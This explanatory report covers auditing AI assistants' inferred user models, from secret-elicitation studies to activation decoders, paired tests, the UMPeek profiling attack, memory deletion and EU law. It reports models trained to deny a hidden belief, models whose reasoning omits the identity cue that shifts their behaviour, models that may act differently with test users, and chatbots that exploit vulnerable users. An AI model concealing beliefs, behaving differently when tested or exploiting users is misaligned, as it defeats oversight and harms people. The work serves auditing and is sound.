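### Testing tools on a belief that researchers planted

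Nobody can look up what an ordinary model believes about a user, so researchers sometimes train a known belief into a model and test which tools can find it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Gemma 2 9B on 500 questions about subjects such as health and lifestyle, with answers that always suited a woman for some copies and a man for others. They also trained the models to deny knowing the user's gender. On new questions where the right answer depended on gender, the models did about as well as one that had been told the gender.

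A smaller model then acted as auditor. It had to guess the gender from the output of one tool and a conversation in which somebody tried to get the audited model to reveal the secret. Tools that read the activations helped, but not when the researchers applied them to the original Gemma, so the useful signal must have come from the planted belief.

However, methods that used only the model's text did better, succeeding more than 90% of the time. When somebody asks the model directly for the user's gender, it can decline without retrieving it, so the activations may not contain the gender at that moment. One of the internal tools also sometimes returned words for both genders, which could mislead the auditor. Some of the text-based methods would not be available to an ordinary customer, because they need more control over the text than a chat window offers.

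Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a plain-language decoder on about a million varied examples, none of which included activations from models with planted secrets. The decoder beat the earlier internal methods on the hidden-gender models and on two other kinds of secret. It matched or beat the best text-based method on two of the three kinds of secret.

Such decoders can be sensitive to how they are trained. A version trained on only one of the datasets identified the hidden gender 91% of the time with the best training setting but 65% with the next best, compared with 50% for random guessing. The decoders also often give wrong answers, and they state their answers confidently even when the evidence is weak, because they were not trained to express doubt.

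Decoders can also miss a lot. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on six facts about each of 100 invented people, such as a favourite food. They then gave a model only a sentence in which one of these people introduced themselves by name, and tested whether the decoder could recover the facts about that person. The decoder answered about 14% of questions correctly for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, while the open models themselves could answer more than 80% of such questions. This comparison is a little unfair to the decoder, because the same models did little better than chance when the researchers rephrased the questions as yes-or-no ones, which suggests that they hadn't learned the facts very reliably. But an auditor can't treat a decoder's failure to report a fact about a user as proof that the model doesn't contain it.

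All these planted beliefs come from training and never change. A belief that a model forms about one person over an hour of conversation may be spread more thinly through the network and may disappear a few messages later. A tool must at least be able to find the planted beliefs.

### What carries over to frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The best evidence that larger models also treat people differently according to who they are is behavioural. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) told models who the user was and gave them tasks where identity shouldn't matter. When the user was a well-known figure in AI, Claude Sonnet 5 was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said it would. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the drop was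 5 points. Of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence when the user was Askell than when the user was an ordinary member of the public.

These shifts are small, and the researchers supplied the identity, so the models didn't have to infer it. More important for auditors, the models rarely mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mentioned it in under 2% of cases, although their behaviour changed significantly. Some older models mentioned it far more often: GLM-4.6 did in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. If this trend continues, a model's reasoning will reveal less about its view of the user, and reading its activations will become more valuable.

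Anthropic has shown that this is possible with a frontier model. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers examined the model with a tool described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One copy of the model describes an activation vector in a few paragraphs of text. A second copy reconstructs the vector from the text alone, and training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. Everything in the vector has to pass through words, rather than through the 128 numbers that BSD uses for information about the user. The tool needs no list of attributes, and its descriptions mention users' traits, such as gender or occupation, when the context implies them.

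This openness helped researchers investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. References to Russian appeared in the descriptions before the message mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They found the same pattern in conversations where the model had switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish.

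The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The model had learned from these examples that a person writing in English might want an answer in another language. An auditor with a fixed list of questions would have been unlikely to ask whether the model thought an English speaker was actually Russian.

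The descriptions also contain many false statements. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several points in a text are more likely to be true. If the claim that the user is a nurse in Leeds appears only once, an auditor should treat it as a lead and test it, for instance by changing the cue that might have caused it. Editing is even less dependable. In one test, researchers tried to change the rhyme that Opus 4.6 was planning for a poem and succeeded about half the time.

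The general approach therefore seems to transfer to frontier models better than any particular probe or number does. Each model needs its own decoder, and BSD's 78% in Llama dropped to 44% in another model of similar size. The models do seem to share some structure. When Holmov and colleagues rotated one model's user vectors to fit another's, the second model's probe read the first model's belief in 53–54% of the cases where the two had disagreed, compared with 30% for a random rotation. But fitting that rotation requires activations from both models, so outsiders can't use it to inspect a closed model. BSD also hasn't been tried on very long conversations or on assistants that combine a conversation with stored memories.

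Access to a model's activations is a bigger obstacle than computing power. Karvonen and colleagues trained their decoder for an 8-billion-parameter model in 10 hours on a single high-end processor, and the one for a 70-billion-parameter model took 90 processor-hours. Anyone can do this with an open model, and Anthropic has released its code and trained versions of its tool for several open models. With a closed model, only the company and people it gives access can read the activations. According to Cywiński and colleagues, outside auditors who test models before release generally don't get this access, so they have to infer the user model from what the system writes.

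A company could share the results without releasing the model, by running an auditor's questions through its own decoder or by giving users a panel like TalkTuner's. Both would require safeguards, because a tool that shows people what a model has inferred about them can also collect those inferences for someone else. Holmov and colleagues warn that people could misuse their method to profile users, and say nobody should use its output to make decisions about individuals.

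## Auditing a deployed system's user model

Auditors who can't read a commercial assistant's activations can still learn a lot about its user model from its replies, and more from its stored records. An audit needs to determine what the system infers about a person, whether the inference is correct, whether it changes the system's behaviour, and whether that change serves the person.

A budgeting assistant that correctly infers that a user has lost their job might ignore this, suggest cheaper groceries, or recommend an expensive loan. An auditor who checked only whether the inference was correct would rate all three responses the same.

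Three kinds of access can help with the first three questions:

| Question | Ordinary use | Stored records | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it infer? | Reveals inferences that affect a visible choice | Show what it keeps between conversations | Can reveal guesses it neither states nor stores |
| Is the inference correct? | Gives only hints | Let the person check each entry | Let an auditor compare a decoded guess with the person's own answer |
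| Does it change behaviour? | Change a cue and compare replies | Edit an entry and compare replies | Edit the guess itself and compare replies |

To answer the fourth question, the auditor has to ask the people concerned or measure something they care about, such as whether they have money left at the end of the month. No kind of access to the system provides this information.

### Changing one cue at a time

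In a *paired test*, the auditor makes the same request twice and changes only one cue about the user. Language models often answer the same request differently each time, so a single pair proves little. Suppose an auditor runs 100 pairs in which only one request mentions losing a job, and records whether the assistant recommends a loan. In 88 pairs, the two replies agree. In the other 12, only one reply recommends a loan: the one with the cue in ten pairs, and the one without it in two. If the cue made no difference, each of those 12 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time.

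In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) used paired tests to find out whether an assistant's memory of a user affects which sources it cites. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles, one of which advanced a false claim or conspiracy theory. A memory could therefore change which articles a model used but not which ones it found. Each model answered each question ten times with no memory and ten times with each of nine short memories, for 3,000 answers in all.

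| Memory | Average change compared with no memory |
|---|---|
| The user likes a particular publisher | That publisher was among the first three sources in 33 to 39 more answers per 100 |
| The user is a Republican | Sources shifted to the right |
| The user is a Democrat | Small shift to the left, possibly due to chance |
| The user distrusts mainstream media and is developing a theory about the election's integrity | Sources shifted to the right, and the false article appeared in about 6 more answers per 100 |
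| The user is a professor, or an estate broker | No significant change |
| The user keeps a houseplant on their desk | No detectable change |

The houseplant memory is a placebo. If it had also changed the sources, the cause might have been the presence of any memory, rather than the information about the user in it. The shift for Republicans was about the same as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in one of every five answers.

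The average for the false article combines very different results from individual models. With the memory about distrust, Claude Opus 5.5 cited that article in 54% of its answers, up from 24%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 26% to 20%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the three OpenAI models never cited it. An auditor should therefore test the exact model a product uses.

These results answer the third question but not the fourth. Someone who likes a publisher may be glad to see it cited more often. Hagar also counted citations of false articles whether they came with a warning or an endorsement.

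Hagar ran the models in open-source software that shows everything the model receives. A commercial product adds its own instructions, tools and memory, so the same model may behave differently there. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same questions into their own accounts. They also sent the questions to the underlying models through an API, which lets programs use a model without any memory of a user. Tesla appeared in 93% of the API's answers to a request for company recommendations, but in only 35% of the answers users received. Some of that gap may come from the products' own instructions rather than from information about each user. Either way, an audit through the API would have misrepresented what users saw. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports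 a similar problem with benchmark scores.

An auditor testing the product itself needs users. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares the options. Real people give the most realistic evidence but are difficult to study in large numbers. Researchers can instead run their own accounts, known as sock puppets, but these tend to behave in less varied ways than people. The paper proposes having AI agents play the users, which lets an auditor test how the system would have treated the same person if they had been older.

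Simulated users can also vary too much. Wang and colleagues found that simulated users with written profiles tended to get more varied recommendations than real users did, and suggested checking simulated users against data from real ones.

### How many users to test

The chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues learned to harm even a 2% minority of users. If an auditor picks 100 users of such a system at random, the chance that none of them belongs to the minority is $0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$, or 13%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the auditor needs $n$ users, where

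$$1 - 0.98^{n} \ge 0.95, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3$$

so the smallest sufficient number is 149.

An audit can include a vulnerable user and still miss the harm, because the harm may appear only on certain topics or after several messages, or the auditor may not recognise it. If the audit detects the harm in half of the vulnerable users it includes, each randomly chosen user has a 1% chance of revealing it, and the number of users needed rises to 299.

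One harmful reply also doesn't show that the system targets anyone, because it may reply the same way to other people. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and the system encourages a dangerous plan in 30% of conversations with them and 5% of conversations with everyone else. Among 100 random users, the auditor would expect 5.5 harmful replies. A system that treated everyone like the majority would produce about 5, too close for the auditor to tell the two systems apart. With 50 vulnerable users and 50 others, the auditor would expect 15 harmful replies in the first group and 2.5 in the second. Finding 50 vulnerable users by random sampling would take about 2,500 people.

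Auditors should deliberately recruit people from vulnerable groups. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) simulates such users, giving each a particular vulnerability and intent, and has them talk to nine chatbots for ten turns. The researchers used an API, so the audit didn't cover what a product might do with months of stored conversations.

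However, auditors can recruit only the groups they think of. In one of Williams and colleagues' tests, the model learned to exploit people who liked red. A random sample is still useful because it may include people with a weakness nobody anticipated. The auditor should report the recruited and random samples separately, since a 30% rate of harm among people recruited for their vulnerability does not show how common the harm is among all users. A model may also recognise test users and behave differently with them, so a good result with simulated users is weaker evidence than the same result with real ones.

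### Working out a hidden profile from choices

A paired test can show the effect only of a cue that the auditor thought to change. The UMPeek method starts from the system's choices and works back to facts about the user that might explain them. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) presents it as an attack. In its scenario, an assistant deals with outsiders, such as colleagues or businesses, on a user's behalf. The outsider can make ordinary requests and see the assistant's replies and actions, but can't ask about its memory.

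UMPeek begins with a list of choices that a type of task leaves open, such as diet when recommending restaurants. Suppose the outsider asks for a restaurant without mentioning diet, and the assistant recommends vegetarian places and leaves out the steakhouses. The resulting hypothesis is that the user is vegetarian, and it includes nothing about the user's health or ethics.

It then repeats the request. If the assistant recommends vegetarian places again, the first answer probably wasn't a fluke, but something about the restaurant request could still explain both answers. So UMPeek switches tasks and asks the assistant to arrange catering, again without mentioning diet. A vegetarian menu supports the hypothesis, and a meat menu contradicts it. If the outsider had asked for meat, a meat menu would be no evidence either way. UMPeek chooses each new task to distinguish between the remaining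 explanations, and in the end accepts only claims with enough support and no contradictions.

Li and colleagues (not the team behind TALENTS) tested UMPeek on nearly 49,000 cases, using four benchmarks and three memory systems. They scored it by checking its claims against facts known to be relevant to each case. Its F1 score was 0.62, compared with 0.10 for the best of seven earlier attacks. Most of those attacks try to extract stored text, which doesn't work when the outsider can't access any.

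Most of UMPeek's performance came from its follow-up requests. On a smaller, balanced set of cases, it scored 0.003 with the text of the first reply alone and 0.65 with the full method. It scored 0.28 when it used a fixed sequence of about 15 follow-ups instead of choosing them. About 63% of its claims matched a known fact. Some of the others may have been true, because the scoring relied on matching words, but an auditor should check each claim with the user.

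The researchers also tested UMPeek on memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. They gave each service conversations with invented users and selected 20 facts that it had retained. With at most three requests per fact, UMPeek averaged 0.50, and the best competing method averaged 0.18. In one case, a request for lesser-known places in Iceland produced a list of camera-friendly spots, from which UMPeek inferred that the user liked travel photography.

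These scores measure how exposed a fact is once a service has retained it, but not how much the service retains, which can be very little. OpenClaw, a personal assistant that the researchers tested separately, retained only 28 of 206 facts. The researchers went on to test 25 of those, and OpenClaw revealed each one in its first reply.

Two of the three defences tested against UMPeek examine one reply at a time. PrivacyChecker checks whether the reply would disclose something inappropriate, and the other reasons about how the outsider might use it. But UMPeek combines many replies that look harmless alone. After 16 follow-ups, it still recovered about 65% as much information with PrivacyChecker as with no defence, and about 90% as much with the other.

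The third defence is a kind of paired test that the system runs on itself. It compares each choice with the one it would have made without personalisation, and withholds choices once the accumulated evidence passes a threshold. This reduced UMPeek's score to 0.19, the lowest of the three, but also made the assistant less useful. Its task score on one benchmark was 0.48, compared with 0.66 and 0.68 under the other two defences. No threshold stopped UMPeek completely while keeping full performance, because recommendations tailored to a vegetarian's diet, for example, also reveal that diet.

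Users could run UMPeek on their own assistants to find out what those assistants have concluded about them. A landlord could run it on an applicant's assistant and learn from its choice of flats that the applicant is expecting a baby. The requests might be identical, but the audit differs from the intrusion in whether the user agreed to it and who receives the result. Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They used invented users for the tests on real services and have published their code. An auditor using the method should get the user's consent, agree on which subjects to test, and give the user the results.

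### Which inferences people accept

Whether an inference serves a user depends partly on whether the user wants the system to make it. In their May 2026 study of inferences from people's ChatGPT histories, Monteiro and colleagues found more curiosity than distress among participants. The average comfort rating was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

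Comfort depended on surprise as well as intrusiveness. Inferences that people rated as both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of 1.7, compared with 3.2 for those that were intrusive but unsurprising and 4.8 for those that were neither. One participant didn't dispute the inference that she might be socially isolated, but she hadn't expected that the system could work it out from her earlier conversations.

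Users can also object to accurate inferences. Participants saw little use in the system knowing 23 of the inferences they rated as accurate. Some thought a tool they used for work shouldn't draw conclusions about their families. Others had given the system information for a single task and didn't want that information to become part of a lasting profile.

Participants' comfort also varied with who would use an inference and why. Average comfort was 3.75 when ChatGPT's provider used it to improve future conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it to choose ads, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act for the user. The questions changed the recipient and the purpose together, so the study can't show which mattered more. Participants were least willing to share inferences about their relationships and most willing to share those about their interests.

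The users wanted different controls for different problems. They wanted to correct or withdraw false inferences, ideally by replying that the system was wrong. Some were happy for the system to keep true but private inferences as long as nobody else could use them. They wanted inferences from a temporary situation to expire, and some wanted to approve each transfer to another company. Seeing the messages behind an inference helped them choose among these controls.

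The participants were mostly young and familiar with AI, and the research tool's inferences may differ from ChatGPT's. The study is better evidence of what kinds of control people want than of how many people want them.

### Showing, correcting, deleting and forbidding

Showing users what a system has inferred about them, on a dashboard like TalkTuner's or in a list of memories, lets them find mistakes. It doesn't change how the system treats them, and it creates a page that a partner or employer might read.

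After a user corrects a false inference, the system can draw the same conclusion again from clues still in the chat history. A system that stores the correction as a lasting entry ("not a parent; asks about children for work") is less likely to repeat the mistake than one that only deletes the error. An auditor can test this by making the correction, starting a new conversation, and repeating a request that previously triggered the wrong assumption.

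Forbidding an inference means telling the system never to draw or use certain conclusions, such as those about health. This protects people who would never think to look at their profile. The ban can also prevent useful care, because an assistant that may not infer despair can't be more careful with a question about painkillers. It is also hard to enforce, because a system can recommend prams without writing the word "pregnant". Paired tests are a better check on the ban than a search of stored records, because they can detect the effects of unrecorded inferences.

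A user may want a system to delete an inference even when it is true, but deleting the record doesn't necessarily remove its influence. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between information that remains readable somewhere, information that still affects decisions, and information that someone could reconstruct from what is left.

Memory systems write new memories from old ones, so when a user deletes a message, a readable summary that repeats it can remain. In a test described in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model produced 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns. The paper also found that one version of mem0, a widely used memory tool, copied the text of a deleted memory into a history table. Similarly, removing something from ChatGPT's memory summary doesn't guarantee that it disappears from the chat history, according to *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless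 Mind* (2026).

Reconstruction of a deleted secret from related messages is harder to prevent. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) placed 456 secrets in long, realistic conversations and surrounded each with ordinary messages that revealed it only in combination. For example, a contract might name a firm, a filing the firm's owner, and a dinner booking the owner's spouse. Deleting the message that stated a secret made the AI assistants less likely to reveal it, because their search tools often missed the remaining clues. But when given all the remaining clues, the same models recovered 85% to 99% of the secrets.

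Zhang and colleagues then let each system delete ten more messages, which a language model chose from 20 candidates. Five well-chosen deletions would have been enough to hide any one secret, but the models could still recover 39% to 76% of the secrets. Many of the clues were not among the 20 candidates. An assistant's failure to answer a question is therefore poor evidence that it has forgotten the answer. The researchers designed the secrets to leave many clues, so these figures don't show how often deletion fails in everyday use.

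*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test by comparing an agent that received a secret and then deleted it with an identical agent that never received it. Any difference between them must come from the deleted information. When asked one direct question, the first agent revealed the secret about two thirds of the time and the second never did. The leak is unsurprising because the researchers had built the memory so that a summary kept a copy of the secret. It stopped when they also removed every summary made from the deleted message and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining messages. This worked because their system had a complete record of which messages each summary came from, which a commercial product may not have.

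### The law in December 2026

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. According to a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, the aim is to let people check that the data are accurate and used lawfully, so that they can more easily ask for corrections or deletion.

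The right of access extends to inferences. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *New EU guidance on GDPR right of access open for public consultation* that the board's draft guidance lists inferred and derived data as personal data. Under the draft, people should receive the actual data, not a summary or a list of categories. A user should therefore see "probably in debt", not just "financial information". The European banks' lobby group, the EBF, understood the draft in the same way and objected that sharing inferred data such as credit scores would put banks at serious risk.

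*The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data* says that organisations often treat inferences as trade secrets and withhold them even from people who ask. It also points out that the right to correct data works best for verifiable facts. A user can prove their date of birth, but can't easily disprove a prediction that they will miss a payment next year or a claim that they sounded angry.

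These rules may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White (*EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). A study for the European Trade Union Institute found that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights (reported in Turki, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, 2026). Uber drivers, for example, have relied on access requests. The package was still a proposal in November 2026, so the existing GDPR remained in force.

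The EU's AI Act deals with influence more directly. Since February 2025, its Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be the system's objective or its effect, so a company can't escape the second ban just by saying it never intended to exploit anyone.

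An assistant that used a person's job loss to push them into ruinous debt could fall under the second ban, but one that used it to sell them slightly more expensive coffee probably wouldn't, because the harm is too small. Gullibility and loneliness aren't on the list of vulnerabilities, so a chatbot that exploited them might be prohibited only if it fell under the first ban. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the Digital Omnibus also includes changes to the AI Act, so a company should check the current text.

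Neither the right of access nor these two bans require a company to decode or keep a model's activations, or to let users and auditors read them. A guess that exists only while the model writes its reply may therefore never appear in the answer to an access request, even if it shaped the reply. Zaman and Garimella see this as a gap in privacy law generally and argue for standards that limit how companies generate, keep and sell inferred profiles.

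### A protocol for an imagined assistant

A hypothetical assistant called Larder plans meals and orders groceries. It stores memories about its users, and the company that runs it earns a commission on some products. The company has given an auditor test accounts and a way to edit the memories stored for them, but no access to the model's activations. The audit could go as follows.

1. **Agree on the rules first.** The auditor and the company write down which inferences Larder may use, such as diet and budget, and which it may not, such as pregnancy. They also define harm in advance, for example steering people in debt towards products that earn more commission. This makes it harder for either side to explain away a bad result later.

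2. **Check the stored records.** The auditor recruits 300 users at random, 50 who are in debt and 50 who have had an eating disorder, with a clinician's advice on how to treat the last group. All of them download what Larder has stored about them. They mark each entry as true or false, as something they said or something Larder guessed, and as welcome or unwelcome.

3. **Look for inferences that aren't in the records.** With the users' consent, the auditor uses UMPeek's approach on ordinary tasks such as a packed lunch, a dinner for friends and a birthday cake. If Larder keeps choosing low-calorie food for someone who never asked for it, the auditor compares that pattern with the stored records and asks the user about it.

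4. **Run paired tests.** The auditor creates identical test accounts and adds one memory to each. One memory says that the user has lost their job, another that they are recovering from an eating disorder, and a placebo says that they have a blue front door. Each account asks for a week of dinners 100 times, starting from the same state every time. The auditor records the price, the calories, the commission, and whether Larder suggests paying later. If it suggests this in 10% of the placebo runs and 25% of the job-loss runs, the difference is nearly three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The auditor then repeats the test with the cue in the user's own messages instead of in memory, because a system may react differently to the two.

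5. **Find out whether the changes help.** People from the relevant group compare the plans without knowing which memory produced which. Their approval isn't enough, since people sometimes like advice that harms them. A dietitian therefore reviews the plans for the eating-disorder group, and a debt adviser reviews the costs for people short of money.

6. **Test deletion.** One account receives a fact about pregnancy and later deletes it, and a matching account never receives it. If the two accounts get different meal plans more often than two untouched accounts do, the deleted fact is still having an effect.

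7. **Report the limits with the results.** The auditor gives separate results for each group. If the random users each have one test conversation and none of the 300 gets a harmful reply, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate of detectable harm in such conversations is below about 1%. If Larder has a million users, that still leaves room for nearly 10,000 people to get a harmful reply. The company should repeat the audit whenever it changes the model, the memory system or the commissions, because any of these could change what Larder does with the same inference.
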